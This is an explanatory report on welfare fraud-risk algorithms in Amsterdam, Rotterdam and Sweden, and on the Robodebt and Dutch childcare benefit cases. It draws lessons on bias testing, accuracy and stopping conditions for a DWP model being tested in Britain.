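The model probably flagged too many applicants because half the cases in its training data were suspicious. A model trained on such data tends to give ordinary applicants high scores, and Lighthouse Reports suggests that a higher threshold would have solved this. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

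The city's own account is more favourable. According to the research platform openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

The sources also disagree about whether the pilot included a proper comparison. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old sift, so the city could not compare the two directly. *Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's official entry in the public Algorithm Register, describes an employee checking applications after the model had labelled them. That check is a useful safeguard, but it does not show which applications a caseworker would have picked without the model.

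The pilot may have been too small to show whether the model was biased. Suppose half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. If the rate for women was 22% higher, the model wrongly flagged 12.2% of them, or about 18 more women than men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in roughly one pilot in six. If the model wrongly flagged a much larger share of both sexes, chance would be a less plausible explanation.

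### Why Amsterdam stopped

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. He and some colleagues wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, decided to end the project in November 2023. He later told the council that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that revealed enormous bias. The council backed his decision in April 2024.

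In March 2022, before the pilot began, the Participation Council had called for the project to end. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's data this way was disproportionate. That objection would have applied even if the model had been fair and accurate.

Smart Check cost the city about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Caseworkers then resumed the initial screening, although the city's analysis had found that they too wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that going back to the old process was also a decision. The city has promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

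Stopping was still reasonable, because the model had not produced the improvement meant to justify it. But the pilot does not show that applicants were better off under the old system.

### Rotterdam's ranking of people already on benefits

Rotterdam's model was closer to the one DWP is testing in that it selected people who were already receiving welfare. From 2017 to 2021 the city ranked its roughly 30,000 recipients by risk score and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. According to a Dutch government answer to parliament published on Officiële bekendmakingen, the city invited these people to an interview and then assessed whether they were entitled to their benefit.

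The model used 315 inputs, including age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* tested the effect of individual inputs by copying the training data and changing one fact at a time. For example, the journalists scored everyone once as a man and once as a woman. Being female, young or a parent raised the score, as did speaking poor Dutch.

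This proves that the model treated those facts as signs of risk, but not that it was wrong to, because the journalists had no figures on how often investigators found violations in each group.

The evidence on accuracy is more damaging. Rotterdam's own evaluation found that its model was only 1.5 times as good as random selection. The advantage DWP claims for its existing review rules implies that they were about 2.5 times as good as random selection in 2024-25. The comparison is rough because the two populations have different error rates, but a model as weak as Rotterdam's would probably make DWP's selection worse.

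Rotterdam's developers had written code to check whether particular groups were over-represented among high scorers, but the city confirmed that nobody used it. The city suspended the model in 2021 and said that similar internal checks had found bias it could not remove.

### Sweden's model for parental benefit

Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, introduced a machine learning model in 2013. It scored applications for temporary parental benefit, which compensates parents who miss work to look after a sick child, and automatically sent those with the highest scores for investigation. The agency refused to say how many people the model had flagged, arguing that this could help fraudsters.

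Journalists instead got the data from a supervisory body, which had concluded in 2018 that the model did not meet the standard of equal treatment. The body released the records behind its report, covering 6,129 people investigated in 2017. The model had chosen 5,082 of them, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random.

Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* found that women were more than 1.5 times as likely as men to be selected, although the random sample showed that they made no more mistakes. Among people who had made no mistake, women were 1.7 times as likely as men to be flagged. The random sample was essential because the model's flags were almost as accurate for women as for men, so checking only the people it selected would have hidden most of this disparity.

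People with a foreign background were about 2.5 times as likely to be selected as others. The model's flags were right 1.2 times as often for them, but those who had made no mistake were still 2.4 times as likely to be flagged. These figures are from 2017, and the agency refused to release newer ones.

The agency later designed its own fairness test, which the 2017 model would have passed. Under this test, the agency looks more closely at a group only if the group's share of the people selected is at least double or at most half its share of the random sample, or if the two shares differ by more than 30 percentage points. A group that made up 20% of applicants could therefore make up 39% of those selected without further checks, even though its members would be about 2.6 times as likely to be selected as everyone else. DWP's threshold for a "notable" difference in its Advances model, a ratio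 of 1.25, is much stricter.

The agency argued that being wrongly selected was not a disadvantage, because a human investigator always made the final decision. DWP has defended its Advances model in a similar way.

Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inspection in June 2025 after the journalists' findings. The agency replied in September that it had stopped using the model just over a month earlier. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) records that the authority closed the case on 18 November because there was no longer anything to inspect, and it did not rule on whether the model had been lawful.

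The agency told the press that it had withdrawn the model to assess whether it complied with the EU's new AI Act. It said it had no plans to bring the model back because employers now supplied absence data, which it expected to be fairly accurate (Computer Weekly, *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*). If an employer's records show that a parent worked on a day she claimed for, the agency has less need to predict who might be cheating.

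### A newer Swedish pilot with better results

Försäkringskassan still selects cases by risk and considers the method useful. Its 2026 report to the Swedish government, *Öka förmågan att använda AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete*, describes a pilot aimed at deliberate fraud. The agency's analysis had found that 8% accounted for 80% of the money lost to intentional incorrect payments. The pilot combined risk-based selection with an analysis of links between people, and led to higher repayment demands and more frequent police reports than the agency's ordinary checks.

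This is encouraging, particularly because the agency compared the new method with its existing one. But the report does not give the size of the improvement, results by group or the number of people investigated in error. It also does not say whether the selection used machine learning.

Police reports are a poor measure of success, too. In 2022 the agency referred 1,686 parental benefit cases to the police. The following year prosecutors reported outcomes in 1,054 cases, of which 249 ended in a conviction or plea bargain. A method that leads to more police reports may be finding more fraud or just making investigators more suspicious.

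### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefit scandal

Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefit scandal often come up in debates about automated welfare checks, but they went wrong in different ways. Robodebt, which ran mainly from 2016 to 2019, automated the calculation of debts. It spread a person's annual income evenly across the year and compared the result with what they had reported each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost their job would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when they had truthfully reported nothing. They had to pay the resulting debt unless they could disprove it. The government later accepted that this use of averaging was unlawful. In the Netherlands, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, many of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned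 over the affair in 2021. The tax authority used a machine learning model, among other methods, to select parents for checks, though the extent of the model's role remains unclear. Much of the harm came from what officials did after selecting parents, such as demanding that they repay entire awards over small mistakes.

The Dutch scandal is therefore the closer comparison with DWP's test, since in both cases a model selects people and staff make the later decisions. It shows that human decisions are little protection if the rules are harsh or officials already assume that the people selected are guilty. Robodebt is a more misleading comparison, because DWP says staff decide whether a claim is wrong, and there is no evidence that the selection model calculates debts. But under both Robodebt and DWP's system, people who fail to produce evidence can lose money even if they did nothing wrong.

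### What DWP could use from these cases

DWP should measure bias on live cases, even if the model looks fair in development. Amsterdam's bias correction worked on past applications but failed to produce equal results on new ones. The researcher Hilde Weerts says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that discrimination can only really be determined "once it has already occurred". DWP plans to retrain its Advances model to reduce disparities, and that correction could also fail on new cases.

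Before its pilot, Amsterdam tested its model on past applications, with no consequences for the applicants. DWP could do this with little extra work by scoring claims that its existing rules or random selection had already sent for review, then comparing the scores with what agents found, so nobody would face an extra review. The random claims would be the most informative. It is not known whether DWP did this before the live test.

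Conditions for stopping a test need to be precise enough to apply when the results are unclear. Amsterdam asked whether its model was unbiased and whether it outperformed caseworkers, but the published accounts include no numerical limits, and officials disagreed about whether to continue for another year. DWP could decide in advance to pause its test if, for example, the model were more than 1.25 times as likely to select people over 55 with correct claims as younger people with correct claims, and the existing rules did not produce a similar gap. DWP would then also need to test its rules for bias, as Amsterdam tested its caseworkers.

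Some of Amsterdam's problems are less likely in Britain. DWP can learn from more than a million completed reviews, while Amsterdam had only a few thousand investigations. DWP could also run a much larger test, since in 2024-25 it completed more than twice as many reviews per working day as there were applications in Amsterdam's whole pilot. If DWP ranks claims and reviews only as many as its agents can handle, it would also avoid a surge in investigations caused by a badly set threshold.

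But the results abroad cannot predict how accurate or fair DWP's model will be. Smart Check covered new applications and the Swedish model covered short absences from work, whereas DWP reviews awards that may have been running for years. Each model also learned from the past decisions of a different group of officials, so the Swedish model's bias against women is not evidence that DWP's model has the same bias.

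The EU's AI Act sets strict rules for AI that public authorities use to determine access to benefits, including a requirement to assess the risks to human rights, but it does not bind DWP. So British claimants have to rely on domestic equality and data protection law, and on DWP's willingness to stop the test. In Amsterdam, an elected official answered to a council that had seen the evaluation and questioned the team about it. The Public Accounts Committee can demand the same information from DWP, but it cannot end the test.
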